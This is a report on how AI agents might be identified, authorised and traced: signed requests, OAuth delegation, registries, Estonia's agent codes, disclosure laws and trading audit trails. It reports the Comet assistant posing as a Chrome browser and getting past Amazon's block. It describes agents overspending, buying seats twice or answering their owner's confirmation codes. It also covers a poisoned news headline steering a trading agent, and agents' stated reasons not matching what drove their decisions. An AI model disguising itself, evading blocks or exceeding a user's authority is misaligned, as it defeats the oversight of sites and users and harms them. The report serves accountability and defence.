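| Header | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The web address where the operator publishes its public keys | agents.example |
| Signature-Input | The parts of the request that the signature covers, its start and expiry times, and the key's identifier | The airline's site name and the operator's address, 10:15 to 10:20, key K-3 |
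| Signature | The signature itself | A long string of characters |

The airline fetches the list of keys from a standard location at agents.example, finds K-3 and uses it to check the signature. It can store the list to avoid downloading it again for later requests. If the operator replaces K-3, the airline can still recognize the operator, because it identifies the operator by web address rather than by key.

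A valid signature proves only that somebody signed those parts of the request with a private key matching one of the public keys published at agents.example. It does not prove that the operator is honest or that the traveller asked for a flight.

The minimum signature does not cover the page or the contents of the booking form. Somebody who copied the headers could attach them to an order for two seats, and the signature would be valid until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. To protect the order itself, the operator must also sign a digest, a short code calculated from the form's contents. They leave the digest optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, but an airline that sells seats to agents would have good reason to require it.

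Stolen keys are another weak point. The operator can remove a stolen key from its list, but each website keeps accepting the key until its stored copy of the list expires. Copies of the draft's sample list expire after a day, so a thief could keep signing purchases at some sites for up to a day after the key is removed.

### Stating what the traveller allowed

Most proposals for delegation start from OAuth, the login standard that lets people give an app access to their calendar without handing over a password. A server issues the app a token, a digital pass that states what the app may do. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, show how a token for an agent could also carry the information needed to trace its actions. Their sample concerns a calendar. Adapted to the flight, it might contain:

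| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The service where the traveller logs in |
| Subject | agent-42 |
| Audience | The airline |
| Delegation chain | traveller-123, then agent-42 |
| Trace number | trip-abc |
| Permission | Book one seat to Lisbon for less than €300 |
| Expiry | 11:00 today |

The hard part is specifying what the agent may do. The sample token grants only "calendar.write", and an equally broad permission to book flights would let the agent spend €3,000. An existing OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can carry details such as an amount, but somebody still has to turn the traveller's words into fields that the airline's computer can check. An instruction like "Make sure I get there" has no obvious translation into such fields. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) regards this translation as the new problem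 and expects existing login systems to remain the foundation.

Many OAuth tokens are "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose tying an agent's credential to a key that the agent keeps, so that a copied credential would be useless without the key.

Sub-agents make delegation harder to check. Suppose the travel agent starts a sub-agent to pay and limits it to €280 for half an hour. Each step should only narrow the authority. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), another draft, explains that existing bearer tokens have no built-in way to prove to an outsider that it did. The airline would have to trust an issuer it may never have dealt with before that the €280 came from a €300 permission and not a €200 one.

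### Looking up the key

Under the Web Bot Auth draft, operators publish their own keys without needing anyone's approval. This keeps the system open to small operators, but a fraudster can also register a new domain and publish keys there. An airline can use the keys to check that it is dealing with the same operator as last week, but it has to decide by other means whether to trust an operator it has never seen.

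The lookup must also check that the key belongs to the address named in the order. Suppose a fraudster publishes key K-9 at his own address and the airline stores it. He then sends an order that names agents.example but signs it with K-9. If the airline searched its files by key alone, it would find K-9, accept the signature and blame agents.example. For the same reason, the short codes in European order messages must be read together with the broker's name.

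Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose adding registries and "cards" to this system. A registry is a list of addresses where agents' keys can be found, and a card gives further information about an agent. Kirazci works at Amazon, and Guerreiro and Meunier work at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and filters traffic for many websites. Anyone may host a registry, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*. Guerreiro, Meunier and Kirazci (2025), in *Registry*, told an IETF meeting that the lists are curated and that their users trust the maintainer.

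Whoever maintains the lists that websites choose therefore has control. If most sites left that choice to a few companies that filter their traffic, those companies could in effect decide which agents got in. The lists are also not what a financial regulator would call a registry, because they lead only to a web address. An investigator would still have to find out which person or company was behind agents.example, whereas the legal entity identifier in an EU order record directly identifies an organisation.

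### Recording the result

Kühlewind and Birkholz want every party to record its own part in a task. The traveller's software would record the instruction, the agent would record its actions and any authority it passed on, and the airline would record the booking. Each record would carry the trace number trip-abc and point to the event before it. Separate records would show when a permission changed, for example because the traveller approved a higher price.

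In this design, the linking number travels with the request. Unlike the US Consolidated Audit Trail, the design has no central repository to link the reports, so investigators would have to collect the records from each party.

Kühlewind and Birkholz use their own flight-booking example to show why linked records are needed. A user asks for a cheap ticket and gets a business-class seat that cannot be cancelled. The request has passed through the user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which agent made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

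An operator could alter its records after a dispute began. To guard against this, a separate party could issue a receipt for each record and keep an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. If the operator later edited a record, it would no longer match its receipt. The log would need to hold only a hash of each record, a short code calculated from it, so the traveller's instructions would stay private.

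A false record can still get a valid receipt. If the agent paid €820 but recorded €280, only the airline's own record would expose the error. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that their design fails if the airline refuses to keep a record, or if all the operators collude. They also designed it for use after the event, so it would not stop a bad purchase.

The four pieces do different jobs, and the Lisbon booking goes wrong in a different way without each of them:

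| Missing piece | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Signature | Another program can pretend to come from agents.example |
| Token | The airline knows the operator but not the traveller's limit, and may sell the agent a €900 seat |
| Key lookup | The airline has a signature that it cannot check |
| Record | The traveller gets the wrong ticket and cannot show who exceeded the limit |

Even with all four in place, the agent could buy the seat twice. Each €280 purchase is within the limit, so the airline must also record that the token has already been used for its one seat. If the agent made the second purchase from another airline, neither airline would see the problem, and only the token's issuer could keep a running total.

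### Identities tied to hardware

Chris Drake's draft *Agent Identity Registry System* (2026) takes a more centralised approach, with three tiers modelled on the system for internet domain names. A governance authority would set the rules and accredit the other bodies, as ICANN does for domain names. Registry operators would keep the master databases. Competing registrars would enrol agents and issue their tokens, as companies such as GoDaddy sell domain names.

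Where possible, each identity would depend on a security chip or a physical security key. The manufacturer puts a secret key that nobody can copy out inside the device. During enrolment, the agent would prove that it has access to the device. The registry operator would check that no other identity in the same part of the registry uses that device, so somebody who wanted a thousand hardware-backed identities would need a thousand devices.

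| Level | What backs the identity | Protection against mass fake identities |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A security chip in a computer | Highest |
| Portable | A smart card or USB security key | High |
| Enclave | A protected area of a processor | Medium |
| Virtual | A simulated security chip | Medium, but none against the company that runs the simulation |
| Declared | Software only | Lowest |

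Drake argues that this would make large-scale identity fraud uneconomic, but that depends on how much a fraudster can make from each identity. If a security key cost €30, a thousand identities would cost €30,000, which would deter a spammer but not somebody who expected to steal €100 with each. Fraudsters could also enrol at the software-only level. Websites could treat that level with suspicion, but this would also penalise the many honest agents that run on cloud servers without a suitable chip.

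A chip also identifies only a machine, which may run hundreds of instances. The more serious gap for accountability is that Drake accommodates human operators but does not require them. A trading registry is useful because it traces activity to a person or a company. An agent with a permanent identity and no responsible owner could build up a bad reputation without anyone having to pay for the damage.

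The April 2026 version of the proposal was meant to become a standard and recommended that governments, companies, academics and civil society share control of the governance authority. In the May version, Drake relabelled the proposal "experimental" and let organisations issue identities under their own domains without any central authority. That version was due to expire on 24 November. It lists a working implementation at 1id.com, Drake's organisation.

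### What is in use and who controls it

Signed web traffic is the furthest along of the open designs. ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests. PPC Land reported that Amazon's AgentCore, a platform for building and running agents, had also adopted signatures, with one key for the whole service. A website can therefore recognise requests from AgentCore but cannot tell which AgentCore customer sent them. Amazon planned to give customers their own keys once the protocol matured.

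| Design | Status in late 2026 | Who controls the keys or identities |
|---|---|---|
| Signed web traffic | Working-group draft that some companies already use | Each operator, and the maintainers of any lists a website trusts |
| Delegation built on OAuth | OAuth is in wide use, but the additions for agents are mostly drafts | The services that issue the tokens |
| Payment networks' schemes | Early schemes | The networks, through the rules for their members |
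| Agent Identity Registry | One person's experimental draft, with his own implementation | Under the plan, a governance authority, registry operators and registrars |

The payment networks have an advantage over the others because purchases already pass through them. Loosemore describes their early schemes as combining a signed instruction, a tightly restricted means of payment and a proper record. For the Lisbon trip, the restricted payment might be a card number that works once, at one airline, for up to €300. Payment for a second seat would then fail even if the airline had ignored the traveller's instructions. This resembles the role of a broker, who must block an order above a customer's limit.

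A card limit would not stop an agent from buying a €290 ticket for the wrong day, and it has no effect when the agent files a complaint or applies for a benefit. Loosemore doubts that anyone yet knows whether the payment approach will work for health, housing or benefits.

### The standards meetings of autumn 2026

The delegation proposals overlap. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found two independent designs called AAuth. One, by Dick Hardt, has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards body. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. WIMSE, an IETF group on identities for running software, is developing a third proposal. An airline accepting agents from everywhere might have to support several of them.

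*OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that in September the OAuth working group began a series of online meetings on whether the standard's long-standing assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. The discussion continued in November at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco. According to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), OAuth and WIMSE members there discussed whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it, a distinction OAuth's designers had not always made. Trading regulators had to settle a similar question before they could label algorithms.

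The same meeting included a session called AUDIT, on tracing what agents do and on whose authority. The history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) records that on 6 July the IETF declined an earlier request for the session. The IETF agenda for November gave it 90 minutes, a third of them for open discussion of the scope and charter of a possible working group, and excluded presentations of particular solutions. Such sessions test whether there is enough agreement to start a group, and a standard would come years later, if at all.

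NIST's work on agent identity is also at an early stage. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues only outlines a possible project, so the airline can't yet use it to check an agent.

### When the agent uses its owner's browser

All these designs depend on the agent declaring itself, and many agents do not. Some run inside the traveller's own browser or phone, where the traveller is already logged in, so the airline receives the same account name, cookies and device details as it would if the traveller were clicking. Monitoring for unusual behaviour may sometimes suggest that a program is in control, but Loosemore points out that it cannot reliably establish what the traveller authorised.

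The airline cannot solve this by rejecting unsigned requests, because people's ordinary browsers do not sign theirs either. Meunier and Major state that a missing signature does not show whether the sender is a human, an honest program or a fraudster. This is the largest difference from share trading. An exchange can refuse any order without the required label because it accepts orders only from its members, while a public website has to serve strangers.

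Operators also have reasons not to declare their agents, since a site may block agents or show them different prices. Companies are already in dispute over agents that do not identify themselves. Signatures therefore work best for operators that want recognition, such as those whose agents sites would otherwise mistake for hostile bots.

### Know Your Agent

Tom Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, advises organisations to prepare both for agents that declare themselves and for those that don't. If an agent declares itself, the organisation should check the operator's signature and whether the person's permission covers the exact action. In either case, it should protect against serious consequences with safeguards that include spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the person before anything unusual or irreversible, a receipt, and a way to undo the result. It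 should treat a valid login as evidence that somebody controls the account, but not that a human took the action.

Suppose the traveller's agent works through the traveller's own browser, the confirmation page fails to load, and the agent books a second seat. The airline cannot tell that software is responsible, but it can notice a second booking for the same passenger on the same flight and ask the traveller to confirm it. The check works equally well if the traveller clicked twice. The CFTC's 2020 principles for futures exchanges take the same approach to electronic orders.

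The confirmation has to reach the person. If the airline emails a code and the agent can read the traveller's inbox, the agent can supply the code itself. A fingerprint or a separate device would be safer, but every extra step also delays customers who don't use an agent. Organisations therefore have to save confirmations for actions where a mistake would do serious harm. Undoing an action afterwards has limits too, since an airline can cancel a ticket but cannot recall a medical detail that an agent has sent to the wrong company.

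Limits on single actions do little to control the total volume. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. People were using the service deliberately, and each objection may have been proper, so no spending cap or confirmation would have reduced the workload. Loosemore accepts that Know Your Agent will not deal with all of this pressure.

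### What identifiers reveal about people

An agent's requests can reveal more than a person's browsing does. Flanagan compares visiting several airline websites with telling an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets the traveller to a job interview without the employer finding out. If the agent uses the same identifier with the airline, a clinic and a recruitment site, those organisations could combine what they know about the traveller.

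The more people share an identifier, the less it reveals about each of them. If a million customers use agents that sign as agents.example, a website can learn very little about any one customer from the signature alone. If each customer has a separate key, as Amazon planned for AgentCore, a website can follow that customer from visit to visit. Amazon's customers are often businesses, but the same design would let websites track an individual. Somebody who runs an agent from a personal domain is even easier to recognise. Meunier and Major suggest keys that represent a company or a role, because a key tied to one person could be used to track them. The operator would then need a private record of which customer was behind each request, or nobody could trace a harmful one.

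Changing keys regularly limits the use of a stolen key, but websites can still link visits made under the same operator's web address. In the Web Bot Auth draft, that address stays the same when the keys change so that websites continue to recognise the operator. Changing the address too would remove the link, both for websites and for anyone trying to connect a spamming agent's activity on several sites.

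An operator could instead give the agent a different identifier for each service, such as A-19 at the airline and H-62 at the hotel. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest this where records need not be linked. The two companies could not match the identifiers, though the issuer could still connect them for a court. But both companies would normally receive the traveller's name, email address and card details, which are enough to match the bookings. Timing may also reveal the connection if a flight and a hotel room for the same dates are booked within seconds of each other.

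The audit records raise the same problem, because their purpose is to link actions across organisations. A trace number that lets an investigator follow the Lisbon trip would also let the airline and the hotel follow it. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose encrypting the number so that only chosen auditors can read it. Even a log entry that contains only a hash reveals that something happened at a certain time.

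With selective disclosure, the agent would show only the part of a credential that a service needs. The airline might learn that the traveller had authorised up to €300 but not why the traveller was going to Lisbon. Flanagan notes that a service can sometimes check an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. The technique cannot hide facts that the transaction requires, such as a passenger's name. It can also fail if the agent shows every service the same signed credential, because the unchanged signature then works as an identifier. To prevent this, the issuer would have to supply a fresh credential for each service or use a more advanced proof.

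Drake's registry is at the opposite extreme, with permanent identities that keep their reputations forever. According to the April version, websites could compare hardware fingerprints to detect when identities in different parts of the registry belonged to one device. That would help expose a fraudster with many names, but it would also link the identities of a traveller who used one laptop and wanted to keep work and medical appointments separate.

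## Government schemes and disclosure laws for agents, 2019 to 2026

The signatures and tokens that engineers have designed for agents work only if operators choose to use them. Among governments, Estonia is attempting to issue official identities for agents, while California and the European Union have passed laws requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine.

### Estonia's announcement

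On 17 June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed an advisory board's proposal to create official digital identities for AI agents. The Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026) calls them "AI ID codes" and says users should be able to restrict an agent, for example, to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment, or acting within a fixed monetary limit. At that stage, the plan covered agents acting for individuals, companies and other organisations.

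Estonia's plan to give AI agents ID numbers was meant to stop people from handing over their whole digital identity. Stan (2026), in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*, explains that an agent usually has to log in as its user, which gives it access to everything the user can reach. This matters more in Estonia than in most countries because its 1.3 million residents use the same digital ID to see a doctor and to sign documents, so an agent given the ID to check a prescription could also sign a contract.

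Gizmodo pointed out that Michal had not explained when the system would start, how the government would enforce it or which agents it would cover. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, rejected the suggestion in some headlines that Estonia was about to give software legal rights. In *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026) wrote that the plan was to extend the country's existing system of identity and delegated authority to software.

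### A second number for each person

Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code. State registers, banks, pharmacies and schools all file their records under it, so two computer systems can match their records on the same person. The code is not secret and appears on invoices and class lists. Knowing somebody's code gives no access to their accounts, because logging in also requires an ID card or a phone-based equivalent, and a PIN.

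The codes also let people act for one another. An accountant who files a company's tax return logs in under her own code, and the tax authority's system holds a record that the company has authorised her. The authority offers more than 190 permissions for tax and customs reporting alone. Each authorisation connects two codes and states what the authorised person may do and until when.

Software has no code, so it cannot appear in such a record. In the design that Ilves described in August, a person would request a second code in the same format but from a visibly different series, probably beginning with 9. A separate register would link it to its owner. Suppose a shop owner called Mari has authorised her accountant and also wants help with her own taxes. The system might then hold these two entries:

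| Who grants the authority | Who receives it | What it allows | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mari's company | The accountant, under her own personal code | File the company's tax returns | 31 December |
| Mari | Mari's agent code, beginning with 9 | Prepare Mari's income tax return, but not submit it | 30 April |

The second entry would let the tax authority tell whether Mari or her agent had filled in the form. Its system could then accept a draft from the agent but refuse to let the agent submit the return.

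The agent code would belong to Mari, not to any particular program. Taavi Kotka, who also once ran the government's information technology, argued that a person might use dozens of agents, in dozens of versions, in a single day, and needed one separate identity to entrust to all of them. This avoids having to decide what counts as one agent, since Mari could replace her software every week without registering anything.

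This choice would make it harder to trace a mistake to a particular agent. If Mari ran three agents under one code and one of them applied for a benefit she was not entitled to, investigators could use the register to identify Mari but not the agent. She or the agent's operator would need a log to show which agent had applied. Hong Kong's investor numbers have the same limitation.

The code would reveal less about Mari than a permanent identifier would in a country without personal codes, because Estonian institutions can already match their records through her ordinary personal code. They would learn only that a machine had acted for her, and how often.

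### The draft narrows

The economy ministry sent out a draft law in October and allowed 12 days for comments. *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), in the Russian-language Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости, reported that practitioners, state bodies and lawyers were critical, while the other ministries kept quiet.

By then the government had reduced the plan. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), summarizing a report by the public broadcaster ERR, says that companies would not be able to register at first and that each individual could register only one agent. The government would see how this worked before going further. If the code belongs to the person, as in the August design, Mari could presumably still use several programs under it. But she could not get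 separate codes for her tax software and her shopping software, which would have given investigators more information.

Leaving out companies rules out many of the most useful cases. The accountant's firm, for example, could not register software to file returns for hundreds of clients. Registration in finance usually works the other way, beginning with the largest firms and often exempting small ones. Estonia has a reason to start with individuals, because a trial with one code per person is simpler to run and the person who registers an agent is also responsible for it.

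### Cybernetica's objections

The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. It sent the ministry 11 pages of comments, called the draft incomplete and contradictory, and warned that it could be dangerous as written. Arne Ansper, the company's development manager, told ERR that registration alone would not make an agent secure, and that the agent would also need a way to log in and sign that was about as strong as an ID card.

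The objection follows from the way personal codes work. Mari's code is safe to print on an invoice because a thief would also need her card and her PIN. An agent code would be just as easy to copy, so its security would depend on how the agent proved it was entitled to the code. An ID card keeps its secret key on a chip, and Mari types the PIN herself. An agent that works while she is asleep has to use its key without her. If the key were an ordinary file on her laptop, anyone who copied the file could act as her agent.

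The damage a thief could do would depend on the permissions. With the entry in the table, the thief could read and alter a draft tax return. If Mari had instead given her agent broad authority to sign and pay, the thief could do nearly everything she could, without breaking the protection on her ID card. Ansper warned that combining weak security with broad authority could lower overall security. That risk is real, but Mari's present alternative is to let the agent use her own login, which has no separate limits. A code with strict limits could be an improvement even if its key were less secure than an ID card.

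Liina Vahtras, the economy and industry minister, answered that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give agents identities of their own. Vahtras argued that the state needed to regulate agents because people already gave them credit card details to buy flights.

This reply addresses the fear of legal rights for software better than it addresses Ansper's point. Mari can show that she did not submit a form only if the tax authority can rely on the difference between her login and her agent's. It can't if somebody else can use the agent's code, or if the agent can still use hers. Registering a code would not protect a credit card number either, because a foreign airline would probably not recognise the code and the agent would still need the card to pay.

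ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system* reports that Estonia's data protection regulator raised a related doubt about what an entry in the register could prove. An entry would prove that Mari had registered an agent code, but to prove that she had authorised a particular payment, an investigator would need the permission in force at the time and a record of what the agent did with it.

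### Checking authority at the service

A separate project at the Information System Authority (RIA), the agency that runs the state's shared digital infrastructure, covers much of that work. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes the project, which has a budget of €1 million and runs from May 2026 to April 2028. While the identity scheme covers how a person gives an agent authority, the project deals with how a public service checks that authority and can later establish what the agent did under it.

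The agency wants services to treat reading information, taking an action, and giving an approval or signature as separate things. If Mari applied for a building permit, for example, her agent might be allowed to fetch her house plans from a register and fill in the application. It would need further permission to submit the form, and the law might still require Mari to sign it herself. She could also withdraw a permission to prevent any further action under it.

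*Kratt Nation*, a paper by an Estonian working group, similarly argues that the limits belong in the systems that receive an agent's actions, according to ComplexDiscovery. The US market access rule follows the same principle by putting the limits at the broker. If the tax authority's computer rejects a submission from Mari's agent code, it does not matter whether the agent misinterpreted its instructions or an attacker had hijacked it.

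The project plans to test all this on a single service and is due to finish in spring 2028. If the register opened long before then, people could register codes that few services could check.

### The bill of November 2026

The State Chancellery was the only government body to approve Estonia's draft bill by the October deadline, and no ministry had done so, Daily Baltic reported. The cabinet nevertheless approved the bill on 12 November. Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026) says the bill would amend the Public Information Act, and adds that the harder question is who authorised an agent's action. According to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), the bill is meant to make clear whether a person or an agent acted, and to keep agents' actions safe, under control and connected to a particular person. Supporters called the plan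 a bold step, and critics called it a publicity stunt.

Cabinet approval does not create the register. The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, must pass the bill before anyone can obtain a code.

Both descriptions of the plan are partly right. The bill is a practical step because it would create an identifier that the country's delegation system needs before it can treat software separately from people. But registration would be voluntary. A fraudster would have no reason to register, and an honest user who found registration tiresome could keep lending the agent a login. The identifier is therefore likely to be most useful to people who want to limit their own agents, and least useful for tracing agents whose owners want to hide.

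### California's bot law

Disclosure laws put the duty on whoever uses the software, and they don't require a register. California's took effect in July 2019, when the main worry was automated accounts on social media. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intention of misleading them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the aim is to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote, and it doesn't apply to anyone who clearly discloses the bot.

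Each of these conditions narrows the law. The law applies if a company's agent poses as a satisfied customer in a discussion forum and recommends the company's mattress, because the company wants readers to believe that a human slept on it and wants them to buy one. A traveller whose agent books a seat on an airline's website without mentioning that it is a program has probably not broken the law. The airline may take the agent for a human customer, but the name, card and order are real, so nobody has tried to deceive the airline about the content of the booking.

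The law's definition of a bot leaves out other agents. It covers an automated account only if a person is responsible for none, or almost none, of the actions or posts. This fits a program that runs its own social media account, but fits badly when an agent shares an account with a human, as when the agent works in the traveller's browser. If the traveller has used the airline account for years and the agent makes one booking through it, most of the account's activity is human.

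Even full compliance would help an investigator very little, because the law requires no identifier or log. It also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would generally have to rely on its broader law against unfair business practices.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes a broader duty of disclosure that applies even without an intention to deceive. Providers, the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, must design it so that people who interact with it directly learn they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this duty. Companies that breach it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

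The words "interact directly" affect how the rule applies to agents. If an agent telephones a restaurant to book a table, the person who answers should learn that the caller is an AI system. If the agent books through the restaurant's website, it may exchange data only with another computer, with no person to inform. The restaurant might want to know in both cases, because an agent can book ten tables as easily as one. But the rule was written to keep people from mistaking a machine for a human, not to help businesses sort their web traffic.

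The Act's rules on records and registration apply to a much smaller group, the "high-risk" systems. Most of these are systems used for purposes on a list that includes hiring, education, creditworthiness and access to public benefits. Three duties resemble those in trading:

- The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Providers, and the organisations that use the system, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws require something different.
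- Providers must enter most of the listed systems in an EU database before selling them, and public authorities must register their use of them.

The hiring agent that Chan and colleagues imagined would fall under these rules. Most of the database is public, so a researcher could look up the product and find its provider and intended purpose. But the entry would cover the product as a whole, which a thousand employers might use. The database does not list the separate copies or the applicants each one rejected. That information would be in the logs, which an employer could delete after six months, perhaps long before any bias came to light. EU high-frequency traders, by contrast, must keep their order records for five years.

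The high-risk rules were also due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The delay did not cover the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

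Most of the agents in this report fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. The list of high-risk uses does not include booking flights and hotel rooms or algorithmic trading. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from the duties it places on organisations that use AI. A traveller who uses an agent to book flights for a personal trip therefore has no duty under the Act to register the agent, keep its logs or tell the airline about it.

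### Amazon and Perplexity

No general law required shopping agents to identify themselves, so Amazon relied on an anti-hacking law when it brought the question to a US court in November 2025. It sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. The user logs in to Amazon and asks for a product, such as a pack of batteries, and the assistant searches, chooses and pays.

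Amazon complained that Perplexity's Comet presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, so Amazon could not tell the assistant from a human customer. It said it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to stop and had then added a technical barrier, which Perplexity soon bypassed with an update. Amazon argued that companies that buy on a customer's behalf should do so openly and respect a shop's decision not to deal with them, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and on a similar Californian law.

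Perplexity replied that the assistant was only a tool of the user. It argued that since the customer was entitled to log in and buy batteries, software the customer had chosen should be allowed to do the same without a separate label. Perplexity also said that login details stayed on the customer's device. It accused Amazon of trying to protect its advertising business, because an assistant that goes straight to the cheapest batteries bypasses sponsored products.

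In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that a court can issue before a trial and that does not finally decide the case. The judge found it likely that Perplexity's assistant, Comet, had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to keep it out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold later that month.

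The ruling depended on whether the assistant had permission to enter, not on whether it had a duty to carry a label. Under its reasoning, an assistant that identified itself could still be acting unlawfully if Amazon had told it to stay away, while a shop that had never objected might have no claim even against an assistant that did not identify itself.

Amazon has the better argument about openness. A shop that can't recognise an agent can't investigate its mistakes or limit how many orders it sends. But Perplexity is right that identification also makes it easy to block an agent, and Amazon offers its own shopping assistant. Share trading largely avoids this conflict because US exchanges may not discriminate unfairly between the brokers that use them, so a broker can identify itself without letting the exchange turn it away at will. Online shops have no comparable duty towards agents, so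 a law requiring agents to identify themselves would strengthen the largest shops unless it also limited their reasons for refusing agents.

### Who must identify what

The schemes differ most in who has to act and in what happens if they don't:

| Scheme | What is identified | Who must register or disclose | Who can look | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's agent code, in the bill of November 2026 | The person behind the agent | Nobody, but an individual may register one code | Authorities, through a shared register | The agent can still borrow its owner's login |
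| California's bot law | The fact that an account is automated | Anyone who would otherwise use a bot to deceive people about a sale or a vote | The person the bot addresses | Possible action under the law on unfair business practices |
| EU rule on disclosure | The fact that a system is AI | Providers of systems that deal directly with people | The person who deals with the system | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
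| EU database of high-risk systems | A product and its provider | Providers, and public authorities that use the product | Mostly the public | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, once the rules apply |
| Amazon's demand in the Perplexity case | The shopping assistant | The company that supplies the assistant | Amazon | Exclusion from the site, if the courts uphold it |

A flight-booking agent shows how little these rules overlap. An Estonian traveller could give the agent a code that the airline cannot read. The airline's staff would learn that it was an AI system if it telephoned them, but probably not if it used the website. The EU database would have no entry for it, and no law in the table would require the traveller to keep a log. If the agent bought the same seat twice, the airline would have to ask the traveller what had happened.

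## Would tags and trails make agents visible?

Some AI agents already trade shares, and their orders go through the same brokers, exchanges and databases as everyone else's. Regulators can therefore see how much trading records reveal about an agent when the whole system is in place. Three incidents outside finance in the summer of 2026 suggest what the same tools could do where no such system exists.

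### Agents with brokerage accounts

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) states that the US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such agents read market data, write an investment case, decide how much to buy and place the order, in some cases with real money.

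A regulator can trace these orders to a customer through the broker and the customer code in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). But the CAT does not identify programs, so a regulator cannot use it to distinguish an agent's orders from those the same customer types by hand. The EU order record identifies only the exchange member's own programs, so it would leave out a customer's agent.

India's system comes closest to covering such agents, because the exchange gives each approved algorithm an identifier and brokers need permission to change the algorithm. That rule would be hard to apply to an agent built on another company's model, because the company may update the model without telling the broker. The agent's behaviour would then change under the same identifier.

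### What the order record leaves out

Ren and colleagues describe a hypothetical trade in shares of the chipmaker Nvidia. On day 1, somebody plants an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", in an agent's news feed, and the agent saves a favourable note about the company. On day 3 it buys 2,000 shares, and on day 5 it buys another 1,000. The firm reviews the trade after a loss on day 9.

| What the reviewer wants to know | What the order record contains | What else the reviewer needs |
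|---|---|---|
| What did the agent order, and when? | The orders, with times, sizes and prices | Nothing |
| What information did it use? | Nothing | The headline, its source and its time of arrival |
| How did day 1 affect day 5? | Nothing | A history of the agent's memory, showing when it saved the note and which decisions used it |
| Which software made the decision? | At most a label for the algorithm | The versions of the model and the prompt, and their settings |
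| Was the agent allowed to place the order? | The account and the customer | The limits the customer or firm had set, and any human approval |

The order record works well for its intended purpose. In the example, the agent's notes list a holding of 3,000 shares, while the broker's statement shows 2,800. The reviewer can use outside records to resolve that discrepancy, but not to find the false headline.

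Regulators could leave the other information out because they expected to find it in the firm's files. Ren and colleagues identify three assumptions behind this: that somebody has written down the program's logic, that the firm's books are the only memory that matters, and that a tested version behaves the same way until the firm changes it. None of these holds for an agent built on a language model. The agent can give a reason for each trade, but researchers have found that such reasons may not accurately describe what drove the decision. Its notes carry over from one session to the next, and an attacker can corrupt them without setting off the firm's risk controls. The agent may also make different decisions from identical inputs.

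A firm could still test the headline's influence by running the day 5 decision again with and without it. The agent may decide differently each time, so one run of each would prove little. If the agent bought in nine of ten runs with the headline and in two of ten without, the firm would have fair evidence that the headline mattered. The firm can run this test only if it has kept the prompt, the memory and access to the same model version. Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Researchers most often recorded the agent's own reasoning, which is the weakest kind of evidence.

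Even with more complete logs, investigators would not always find the cause of a failure. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed tasks that several agents had worked on together. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of the failures but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

US bank regulators have not yet closed this gap. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency replaced long-standing guidance on how banks should test and monitor their models. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving. ESMA's briefing of the same year instead applies existing duties to AI.

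### One headline and 400 agents

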